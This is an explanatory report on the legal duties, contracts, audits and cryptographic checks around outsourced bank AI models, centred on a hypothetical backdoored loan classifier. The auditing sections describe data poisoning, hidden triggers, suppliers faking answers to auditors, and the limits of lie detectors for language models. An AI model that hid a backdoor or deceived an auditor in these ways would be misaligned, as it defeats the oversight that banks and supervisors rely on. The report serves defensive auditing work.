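- It makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Retraining the classifier on the bank's own loans could qualify, unless the firm had assessed such retraining in advance.
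- It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general language model to judge whether applicants can repay.

The original provider must then supply the bank with information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier's terms of use that forbid credit decisions can therefore leave the bank with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

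Article 15 of the Act, which covers cybersecurity, requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its behaviour. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The wording fits an outsider who poisons the credit bureau's records much better than a builder who plants a backdoor in its own product. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body, so a dishonest builder such as Snoogle would be certifying itself.

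Article 15's security requirements apply to the loan classifier but not to fraud detectors, even though fraud detectors face stronger attackers. The classifier is under the stricter rule because its mistakes can deny people credit.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

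The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage their computer systems and technology suppliers. It covers both fraud detection and lending. A firm that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for complying with the law, whatever the contract provides. A classifier that the supplier hosts clearly counts as such a service. A model file that the supplier delivers once, with no updates or support, might not, because DORA defines these services as ongoing.

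Unlike the US proposal, DORA also prescribes some contract terms. Every contract must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data and how the bank recovers its data if the supplier fails. It must also require the supplier to help during an incident, at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to give notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and must provide for a transition period on exit.

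European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the largest cloud companies. The lead authority can demand information from a supplier, penalise it for refusing, inspect it and issue recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier. A small firm that builds loan classifiers is unlikely to be on the list, although the cloud company that hosts its model may be.

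### Where the UK and Japan differ

The UK has no general AI statute like the EU's, but it is distinctive in holding individual managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the Bank of England's principles on model risk, larger banks should make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, including supplied models. If the loan classifier fails, the regulator knows which manager is responsible, and she can't pass that responsibility to the outside firm. The UK can also place critical suppliers under direct oversight, but there the Treasury chooses them.

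Japan applies its existing financial laws whether or not a firm uses AI. The Financial Services Agency published its March 2026 discussion paper to guide dialogue, not to set supervisory expectations, and plans to revise laws or guidelines only where the nature of AI requires it. The agency also warned that not trying new technology carries risk, and promised not to intimidate firms when problems arise. Japan's Banking Act requires a bank to ensure that contractors carry out the bank's work properly, so the bank still answers for the result. The Act also lets the agency demand reports from those contractors without first designating them as critical.

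### What the contract has to settle

The contract sets out what the firm owes the bank, which no supervisor's guidance covers in any detail. Another National Law Review article, on the OCC's framework, recommends considering a separate AI addendum that covers data use, AI suppliers further down the chain, changes, incidents and liability. A standard contract that predates AI may cover stolen files but not a manipulated model.

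Data terms need to cover models trained on the bank's records as well as the records themselves, since deleting the records doesn't affect those models. The contract can forbid the firm to train other models on the bank's data and require it to destroy any trained in breach. For agents, Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends writing limits that the bank can test. For example, a clause might allow the agent to read only the current applicant's file and require it to stop when two income figures disagree, whereas a clause promising "appropriate use of AI" would be hard to enforce.

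A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so the bank has to make the firm impose the same terms on its subcontractors and accept liability for them. This is difficult with open-source software, because the licences usually disclaim all liability. A firm that uses an open-source library has to accept liability that it usually can't pass on to the library's developers, so it may charge more or refuse the terms.

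A contract that requires notice of changes needs to define a change, because a supplier can alter the model's decisions without releasing a new version. The bank could ask for notice whenever more than 5 of 1,000 agreed test cases get a different result. This threshold would catch a model that had become more lenient, but not a new backdoor, which doesn't affect ordinary cases. The contract therefore also needs to list changes that require notice regardless of their effect on the test results, including a new base model or retraining by a different subcontractor.

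The contract's definition of an incident also matters. Many contracts require notice when someone gains unauthorised access to personal data, but a poisoned classifier may involve no such access, and an agent can alter an account through its normal permissions. For suppliers that resist strict promises about agents, Mayer Brown suggests limiting the bank's remedy to material violations but requiring the supplier to report every action outside the agreed limits. These reports are useful because a single payment to the wrong account might be too small to claim for but still be the bank's first evidence that someone has taken control of the agent.

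The firm's cooperation after an incident helps little if the evidence no longer exists. A borrower on a five-year loan may default in the fourth year, long after the firm has deleted its training files. But the bank also wants the firm to delete those files to protect the bank's customers. The firm could return a complete copy of the training data, code, settings and random numbers for the bank to store. If the firm objects that this reveals its methods, the two sides could deposit the copy with a third party that releases it only during an investigation.

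Liability is usually the hardest point. American Banker's article states, without giving a source, that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Suppliers have a fair reason to want a cap. Their fee reflects the cost of building a model, but the loss depends on how much the bank lends, and a firm that earns €250,000 a year from a classifier can't bear the losses on every loan the bank makes with it. Insurance may not cover the difference. The same article reports that since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Such clauses would apply to the language model that reads payslips but not to the loan classifier, which isn't generative.

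An exit clause usually gives the bank time to move to another supplier while the old one keeps the service running. That works if the supplier has raised its prices or is closing down, but if the bank suspects a backdoor, it can't safely keep using the classifier for another six months. It needs a replacement that doesn't depend on the supplier, such as a simpler model of its own or enough loan officers to decide cases by hand. The contract must also let the bank stop using and paying for the service immediately.

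### Bargaining power

The US agencies have acknowledged that some banks have little power to negotiate. In September 2026 they issued a joint statement on core service providers, the companies whose systems run a small bank's accounts, payments and online banking. The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight* describes the agencies' concern that a few large providers hold much of this market. Community banks had reported difficulty getting information, negotiating terms and monitoring the service.

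The agencies listed contract features that can trap a bank, including undefined fees for leaving, late billing and restrictions on connecting other suppliers' products. They will consider such terms when deciding how closely to supervise a provider. A community bank that wants a loan classifier from an independent firm may find that its core provider won't connect the classifier, or offers its own model instead. The bank may then accept a model because of its existing software contract rather than any test of the model.

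The agencies also wrote that they might act directly against a core provider by treating it as an "institution-affiliated party", a legal category that includes a bank's directors and employees. Independent contractors fall into this category only if they knowingly or recklessly take part in misconduct, but a broader provision covers people who participate in a bank's affairs. The OCC and the FDIC adopted a new definition of unsafe or unsound practices in September 2026, but PwC (2026) notes that the definition doesn't apply to institution-affiliated parties. Action against a provider would therefore have to rely on the older standards.

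This gives core providers a reason to offer better terms, but the joint statement doesn't entitle any bank to them. It also doesn't cover every AI supplier, so it doesn't help a small bank that uses a large technology company's language model through a standard online agreement. The proposed third-party guidance would allow a bank with little leverage to go ahead if it understood the remaining risks and found them acceptable, especially when it had few alternatives. The bank would avoid criticism for a weak contract but would still bear the loss if the model failed.

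Banks can gain some leverage over suppliers by acting together. In November 2026 three trade groups set up the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council to write shared standards for technology suppliers. National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026) reports that the FDIC and state regulators will attend as observers. The standards will be voluntary, and a bank that relies on an assessment will remain responsible for its supplier. A supplier might find it harder to ignore a standard used by hundreds of banks than one small bank's request for notice of model changes. However, two of the three groups represent financial technology companies, so the standards may be less strict than banks would like.

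### Who owes what when the classifier has a backdoor

Suppose a borrower confesses that she paid for a trigger, and the bank discovers that 300 people used it over two years to borrow €20,000 each. Of these, 120 defaulted, and the bank lost 75 percent of what it lent them, or 120 × €20,000 × 0.75 = €1.8 million. The investigation cost another €300,000. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of €250,000, the bank recovers about an eighth of its €2.1 million loss.

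Whether the cap applies depends on who planted the backdoor. Courts in many countries refuse to let a company limit its liability for its own fraud, so a firm that deliberately sold approvals would probably owe the full amount, though it might be bankrupt by then. If an intruder altered the model in the firm's build system, the firm has at most been careless, and the cap will often hold. The hardest case is a dishonest employee acting alone. In Germany, for example, a company can't exclude liability in advance for its own intentional wrongdoing, but an individually negotiated contract can exclude liability for an employee's. The bank should ask for a contract that removes the cap for deliberate acts by the firm, its staff or its subcontractors.

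None of this changes what the bank and its customers owe each other. Borrowers who used the trigger still have to repay their loans, and refused applicants are entitled to the same treatment as if the bank had built the model itself. US law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, and the OCC's framework notes that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. If the backdoor could also turn approvals into refusals, the bank would have to find the people it had wrongly refused. For failures of generative and agentic AI, the framework suggests identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each and independently checking that the bank has remedied it, and these steps would also suit a classifier.

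Finding those people may be easy or nearly impossible, depending on the type of backdoor. If the model contains a hidden signature check and the bank has located it, the bank can run the check on every old application and list the ones that carried a valid signature. Otherwise, the bank has to rescore the old applications with a replacement model. If it had approved 20,000 loans and two models without backdoors would disagree about 3 percent of them, it would have to review about 600 ordinary disagreements along with the 300 tampered applications.

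An applicant usually has no contract with the outside firm and would find it hard to sue. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it. In the EU, a vendor that hosts the classifier and calculates her score could therefore owe her an explanation, unlike a firm that delivered the model file and never saw her application.

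The bank's duty to report the backdoor also varies by country. None of the three US documents requires a report, but a separate 2021 rule gives a bank 36 hours to notify its regulator of a computer security incident that has materially disrupted its operations or is likely to. The rule also requires suppliers to warn their banks about incidents that disrupt or degrade a service for four hours or more. A backdoored classifier keeps running normally, so the firm could argue that it had nothing to report. The bank would still have to file a suspicious activity report about the suspected crime. DORA requires a first report within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of an incident, but only if the incident counts as major. UK banks have the broadest duty, because they must tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told.

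| Who owes | To applicants | To the supervisor | To the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Correct reasons, and a remedy for wrongful refusals | Evidence that it managed the model properly, and incident reports where the law requires them | – |
| The firm, if it planted the backdoor | Little directly, unless it calculated the scores | Provider's duties in the EU from December 2027; possible direct action in the US | Probably the full loss, if the bank can prove fraud and the firm can pay |
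| The firm, if an intruder planted it | The same | Provider's duties in the EU, including Article 15 | Notice, repair and cooperation under the contract, and damages up to the cap |

The bank will probably have to prove that the backdoor was in the model on delivery before it can claim anything from the firm. The firm can reply that a bank employee added it later. If the firm signed the file and the bank kept the original, the bank can show that the firm released the model with the backdoor in it. The signature won't show whether the firm or an intruder put the backdoor there, and most of the €2.1 million may depend on who did.

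## What may a bank audit, and what can an audit prove?

A bank can inspect only as much of a supplier's work as the law or its contract allows. If the two sides didn't agree on access before signing, a supplier under suspicion has little reason to grant it later.

### Access rights in the US and the EU

US banks have no general right to inspect a supplier's model. The April 2026 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and other agencies isn't binding, but its chapter on vendor products describes sound practice. Under this guidance, a bank should understand how the vendor designed the model, what data it used, whether the approach makes sense and how well the model performs. The bank should also keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and justify any changes made to suit its own business. The guidance doesn't specify how much a bank must see before relying on a model,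 so access depends on what the bank can negotiate.

EU banks have stronger rights when a technology service supports a critical or important function, as a hosted loan classifier probably would. DORA, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the contract to give "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, a third party it appoints and its supervisor. All three can copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations, and the supplier can't use its other contracts to obstruct these rights.

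Despite the word "unrestricted", the two sides can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights, for example because 40 banks' applications are on the same servers. Suppliers and banks have struggled with the wording. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, has published a question in which the wording is described as "very troublesome" and in apparent conflict with more detailed rules.

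Under a regulation that supplements DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, a bank can send its internal auditors to a supplier, appoint outside auditors or, where appropriate, join other clients in a pooled audit. If 40 banks each spent five days a year auditing the same supplier, it would have to host 200 days of audits. One pooled audit of 20 days could replace them and go deeper than any single visit. The bank may also use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides, but for critical functions it has to judge whether they are sufficient and can't rely on them alone over time.

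None of these provisions mentions a model's parameters, training data or training code. A supplier could open its access logs and offices to auditors and still argue that the training code isn't part of the service. To avoid that dispute, the contract should list each item the bank may examine.

### Validation, audit and inspection

Validators assess whether a model's design and data make sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor whether its performance changes as customers or markets change. Under the US guidance, they need the expertise and independence to criticise the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

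By comparing actual defaults with expected defaults, a bank may detect the effect of a backdoor without being able to identify the cause. Suppose again that 300 of a bank's 20,000 borrowers used a trigger and 120 of them defaulted. If 3 percent of the other borrowers defaulted, the bank would see 711 defaults instead of the 600 it expected. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, but a mild recession easily could.

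An audit of a supplier's controls examines how the firm works, such as who can change the model file and whether anyone reviews the changes. It doesn't show whether the firm's classifier is good, since a firm with excellent controls can still build a poor one. According to the guidance, the bank's own internal audit department evaluates whether the bank's validators work rigorously and follow the bank's policies, and generally doesn't repeat the validation itself.

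US agencies can examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, and EU supervisors have the access rights described above. These inspections are meant to inform the supervisor, and they don't certify a supplier's model on a bank's behalf. Examiners may also look at more than the model's accuracy. Mayer Brown notes that under the OCC's November framework, activity outside an AI system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A bank that uses an agent therefore needs a record of what the agent did as well as evidence that its answers were right.

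### What an assurance report covers

Many technology suppliers hire an accounting firm to write one report for all their clients instead of hosting each client's auditors. A common type is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 2 report always covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation.

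A Type 1 report assesses whether the supplier had suitable controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Both contain the supplier's description of its system and the accountant's opinion, and a Type 2 report also lists the tests and their results. The bank should check which services the description covers, which controls the supplier expects its customers to operate, and whether the report leaves out subcontractors, which the rules permit.

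A clean audit report may be accurate and still not show whether the data was poisoned. If the credit bureau sends the outside firm a file containing 201 invented loans, the accountant might confirm that the firm loaded every record without errors, but an audit of the firm's controls doesn't check whether the borrowers exist.

The report may also miss a backdoor because the accountant checks only a sample of code changes, and only for approval. Suppose the firm requires a second employee to approve every change to its training code, and the accountant checks 25 of the year's 400 changes. If one change added a backdoor, the chance that the sample includes it is 1 in 16. Even if the sample does include it, the accountant would find a genuine approval if the firm's managers had ordered the backdoor.

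Certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, have similar limits. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI, shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI risks, but not that any particular model is sound. These documents still help the bank judge the threat from outsiders, because a firm with good access controls is harder to break into. To learn more, the bank can ask the supplier to have its accountant test controls specific to models, such as a check that the file used for training matches the one the bureau sent.

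### Four levels of access

Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| What the auditor can examine | What it could reveal | What it could miss | What the supplier gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Poor accuracy, unequal treatment of groups, some evasion and membership inference | Backdoors with an unknown trigger, the source of poisoned data, answers faked for the auditor | Answers that could help someone copy the model |
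| Parameters | Crude backdoors, more ways to evade the model, a file that differs from the approved one | Well-hidden backdoors, the effects of plausible false records | The model itself |
| Training data and code | Clumsily invented records, visible triggers, use of unauthorised data | Whether this data and code produced the model, convincing false records | Its methods, and possibly other clients' records |
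| A witnessed or repeated training run | Undeclared data or code, a substituted model, and tampered random numbers if the bank controls them | Convincing false records, flaws in a base model or library used in the run | All of the above, plus staff and computing time |

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least access to a model's outputs. The same training data or code can produce models that behave quite differently, so auditors must test the trained model to learn what it does. Cen and Alur add that such tests work better on AI systems than on people, because employees can hide their true preferences from an auditor, while a model's answers match how it would behave in practice.

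That last point assumes that the supplier passes on the model's real answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, and trained software to spot these false answers. When the software saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it did about as well as guessing (0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection), regardless of how many queries it made or how much computing power it had.

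Access to the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. Access to the model's last internal layer added 0.06, the first added 0.05, and the middle one added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. A bank that had kept a copy of the approved classifier could do much better by running the same applications through its copy and comparing the answers.

Deeper access helped much less when Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a model treats two groups. Access to the internal layers cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's software was large enough to use them. A bank checking a hosted score for discrimination should therefore negotiate for more test applications before asking for the parameters. Both experiments used small artificial classifiers with five inputs, so the exact numbers won't carry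 over to a real credit model.

Auditors have the strongest reason to look beyond a model's outputs when the failures they are looking for are rare. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that tests of outputs are unreliable for finding backdoors. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which small changes to an application move the score most, instead of searching by trial and error. This would quickly expose a weakness such as the favourable loan purpose. It would help much less against a builder who hides a backdoor well, because some backdoors have been proved undetectable even to someone who can read every parameter.

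Deeper access can also make an auditor overconfident. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors for four language models. With full access and the most training data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other types, and for some types, more access to the model made them worse. A bank's backdoor detector trained on known triggers could likewise perform worse on new ones.

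Casper and colleagues also argue for access to training data, which helps auditors investigate poisoning and trace a fault to its source. But a dishonest firm could show the auditor different data or code from what it used to train the classifier. To confirm that the data and code produced the finished model, someone has to watch the training, repeat it or obtain a proof of it.

### Secrecy and security objections

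Suppliers object that auditors could leak what they see. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably a company's most valuable intellectual property, and warn that overly broad access could undermine the company's competitive advantage or expose weaknesses to attackers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that even limited access to a model's internals may reveal details of its design. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, but Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated.

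Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks by auditors. A supplier could let auditors run tests on a model's parameters remotely without being able to copy them. It could host auditors in a secure room, as nuclear sites do for international inspectors. It could also bind them with confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, which are standard in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that a supplier's own staff may be a greater danger than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit those staff.

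These safeguards protect the supplier from the auditor, but a dishonest supplier could still deceive the auditor. In one version of remote access, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the supplier then runs the tests on the real ones. The supplier could run them on a clean model instead.

Working on site doesn't guarantee full access either. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to leading companies' model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

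The secrecy objection is weaker for the loan classifier. If the bank runs the classifier on its own computers, it already has the parameters, and if it supplied the loan records, it has those too. Only the firm's code and any records from other lenders remain secret. The bank could appoint an auditor to examine both and report only the findings, although it would have to trust the auditor. A company that sells a base model to thousands of customers has far more to lose from a leak, and a single bank has little power to insist on an audit.

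### Repeating the training

The most direct way to check a builder's work is to repeat it. Retraining a classifier on 100,000 loans might take a few minutes or hours on ordinary computers, but retraining a large base model could cost many millions of dollars. Repetition is therefore practical mainly for the smaller models that banks commission.

Two training runs may produce slightly different models even if both were carried out honestly. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference. The bank and the firm can reduce it by using the same software versions, hardware and random numbers.

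If the models still don't match exactly, the bank can't tell a rounding difference from a small deliberate change. The simplest solution is to discard the delivered file and use the model from the repeated run. A backdoor that the firm added to its own copy then does no harm. The bank still has to read the training code, which could also insert a backdoor, and check the libraries that the code uses.

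To keep the firm from hiding a backdoor in the random numbers, the two sides can generate them jointly in four steps.

1. The firm sends the bank hashes of its final training data, its code and a long random number that it keeps secret.
2. The bank replies with a random number of its own.
3. The firm reveals its number, and the bank checks it against the hash.
4. Both add the two numbers, dropping any digits beyond the agreed length, and use the result as the seed from which a public program generates every random number in the training.

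For example, if the firm chose 7,314 and the bank chose 5,002, the sum would be 12,316 and the seed would be the last four digits, 2,316. The firm had to choose before it saw the bank's number, so it couldn't steer the result. In practice the numbers need to be far longer, because the bank could hash all 10,000 four-digit numbers to find the firm's. The firm also has to fix the data and code before it learns the seed, or it could adjust them to suit the seed. It shouldn't be able to restart after seeing the seed, since a hundred restarts would let it pick the most convenient of a hundred models.

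Goldwasser and colleagues mention a version in which several servers generate the random numbers and at least one must be honest. Both versions require an agreed training procedure, and a bank that hires a firm for its expertise often doesn't have one.

### Proving the training without revealing the data

A firm that won't let the bank repeat the training could instead give the bank a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The firm first commits to its data and model in a form that it can't change later and the bank can't read. It then proves that a public training procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the committed model.

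*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such proof for XGBoost, the decision-tree method that many lenders use. Two of the researchers work at JPMorgan. Proving every step of training would take too much computation, so the method checks the finished trees. It runs each training record through each tree, adds up the errors in each leaf (an end point of the tree), and confirms that every leaf has the right value and every split was the best available. It can check many trees at once.

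The procedure also has no random input, so the firm has no random numbers to tamper with. But the proof accepts false records as readily as true ones. XGBoost starts by giving every applicant the overall default rate, then corrects this estimate tree by tree. In a standard version, the value of a leaf is

$$w=\frac{\sum_i (p_i-y_i)}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\lambda}$$

*pᵢ* is the current estimate for borrower *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 if she defaulted and 0 if she repaid, and λ limits the size of the correction. The model subtracts a fraction of *w*, such as a tenth, from the log-odds of each borrower in the leaf.

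Suppose one leaf contains exactly the segment with 40 defaults on 200 loans, the overall rate is 5 percent and λ is 1. Then *w* is (10 − 40)/(9.5 + 1), or −2.86, and the first tree raises the segment's estimated risk from 5 to 6.5 percent. If a broker has added 201 false records of repaid loans to the segment, *w* is −1.00 and the estimate rises to 5.5 percent. Later trees widen the gap. Both values are correct for the data the model received, so the firm could prove that it calculated either one correctly.

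The proof is more useful if the credit bureau commits to its file separately. Melissaris and colleagues note that the data and the model can belong to different parties. The firm could then prove that it trained on exactly the file the bureau committed to, without showing the bank the records. If the bank later found false loans, it would know that they came from the bureau's file and not from the firm.

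Proof systems can also have flaws. Many use whole numbers that wrap round to zero at a limit. If the limit is 1,000, then 1,003 counts as 3, and a dishonest firm might exploit this to make a bad split look like the best one. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this kind in earlier proofs and added checks to close them. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing proofs for decimal data verify a rounded version of a calculation, not the exact one. In *ZKBoost*, the rounded model's accuracy was within 1 percent of ordinary XGBoost's. An applicant near the threshold could still get different decisions from the two models, so the bank should run the rounded one, which the proof covers.

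Training is much harder to prove for neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving how a language model was trained. Instead, the supplier commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the supplier proves how the model performed on them. Because the supplier commits first, it can't tune the model to the test. The table compares the reported resource requirements.

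| Method | What it proves | What researchers tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024), cited by Liang and colleagues | Each step of training a neural network | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per step |
| A 2024 proof of private training, cited by Liang and colleagues | Training with differential privacy | A standard set of small images | Around 100 hours |
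| Melissaris and colleagues | That a committed dataset produces a given XGBoost model | Three datasets, including credit card or loan defaults | 3 to 6 times faster than an earlier method, in a simpler test on random forests |
| Liang and colleagues | A committed language model's result on chosen texts | Models with up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds at the largest size, and under half a second to check |

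At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 training steps would take about 104 days. The 131 seconds cover only the model's main operations, measured on texts of 512 tokens, or roughly a page, and a full mortgage file is much longer. The proof applies to a rounded copy of the model and can't show how the supplier trained the model. A backdoor would go undetected unless one of the test texts happened to contain the trigger.

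The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that combines the two approaches. The supplier proves that a committed dataset produced a committed model. Auditors can later request calculations on the dataset or the model, each with its own proof. A bank could ask how many loans in the segment ended in default and compare the answer with its own records, without seeing the supplier's data.

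### Is the hosted model the one the bank approved?

A proof about one model is of little use if the vendor runs another. If the bank has the model file, it can compare the file's hash with that of the model the proof covers. If the vendor hosts the model, the bank can ask for attestation, a hash signed by protected hardware. The hash has to cover the model's parameters as well as the program, or the vendor could change the parameters without changing the hash. The bank should also send a new random number with each request and require the processor to include it in the signed reply, so that the vendor can't reuse an old reply.

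Attestation identifies the model but, like a signature on a file, doesn't rule out a backdoor. It also depends on the chip's signing key, so anyone who extracts that key can sign a false statement.

Some cryptographic systems instead prove that a committed model produced a particular output. Liang and colleagues cite two such systems for language models. The bank would need a separate proof for each score it checked, but it could pick a few scores at random after receiving them, provided the vendor was required to keep the data needed for the proofs.

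The bank can run a test that takes less effort by mixing applications with known scores into its normal traffic. Suppose the vendor secretly uses another model for 5 percent of requests, and the two models' scores always differ, even if only slightly. With 60 hidden test applications, the chance that at least one exposes the swap is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. This works only if the vendor can't tell the tests from ordinary applications.

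Tests of language models need more repetitions because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the approved version refers a certain borderline case to a loan officer 70 percent of the time, and a replacement does so 50 percent of the time. A bank that compares 100 answers from each and accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect the difference about 84 percent of the time. If the rates were 70 and 68 percent, it would need about 9,300 answers from each to detect the difference as often. No such test would detect that the approved model had been replaced with a copy containing a well-hidden backdoor.

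### Evidence to request at each handover

An auditor can use the table below to choose what to ask for, depending on which handovers involve an outside party.

| Handover | Evidence to request | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, from provider to builder | A provenance record, a hash or commitment from the provider, and a sample of loans traced to the lenders' accounts in each segment | That the untested records are true and that nobody left out defaults |
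| Base model, from supplier to the bank or another builder | A signed file or dated version, and results on tests chosen after the supplier fixed the model | What the supplier trained it on, and how it behaves on untested inputs |
| Finished model, from builder to operator | The signed file, training data and code, and a repeated run or proof of training with jointly chosen random numbers | That the data were honest, and that the libraries and any base model were safe |
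| Inputs, from user to operator | The bank's copy of each input, the application documents, and attestation of the program that reads the inputs | That the applicant told the truth, and that nobody copied the inputs outside the protected hardware |
| Outputs, from operator to user | Scores for hidden test cases, attestation or proofs for selected scores, and a log of model versions | That the approved model has no backdoor |
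| Software and services, from a fourth party to the supplier | A bill of materials, and an assurance report that includes subcontractors | That the listed components are safe, and that the list includes the tools used to build the model |
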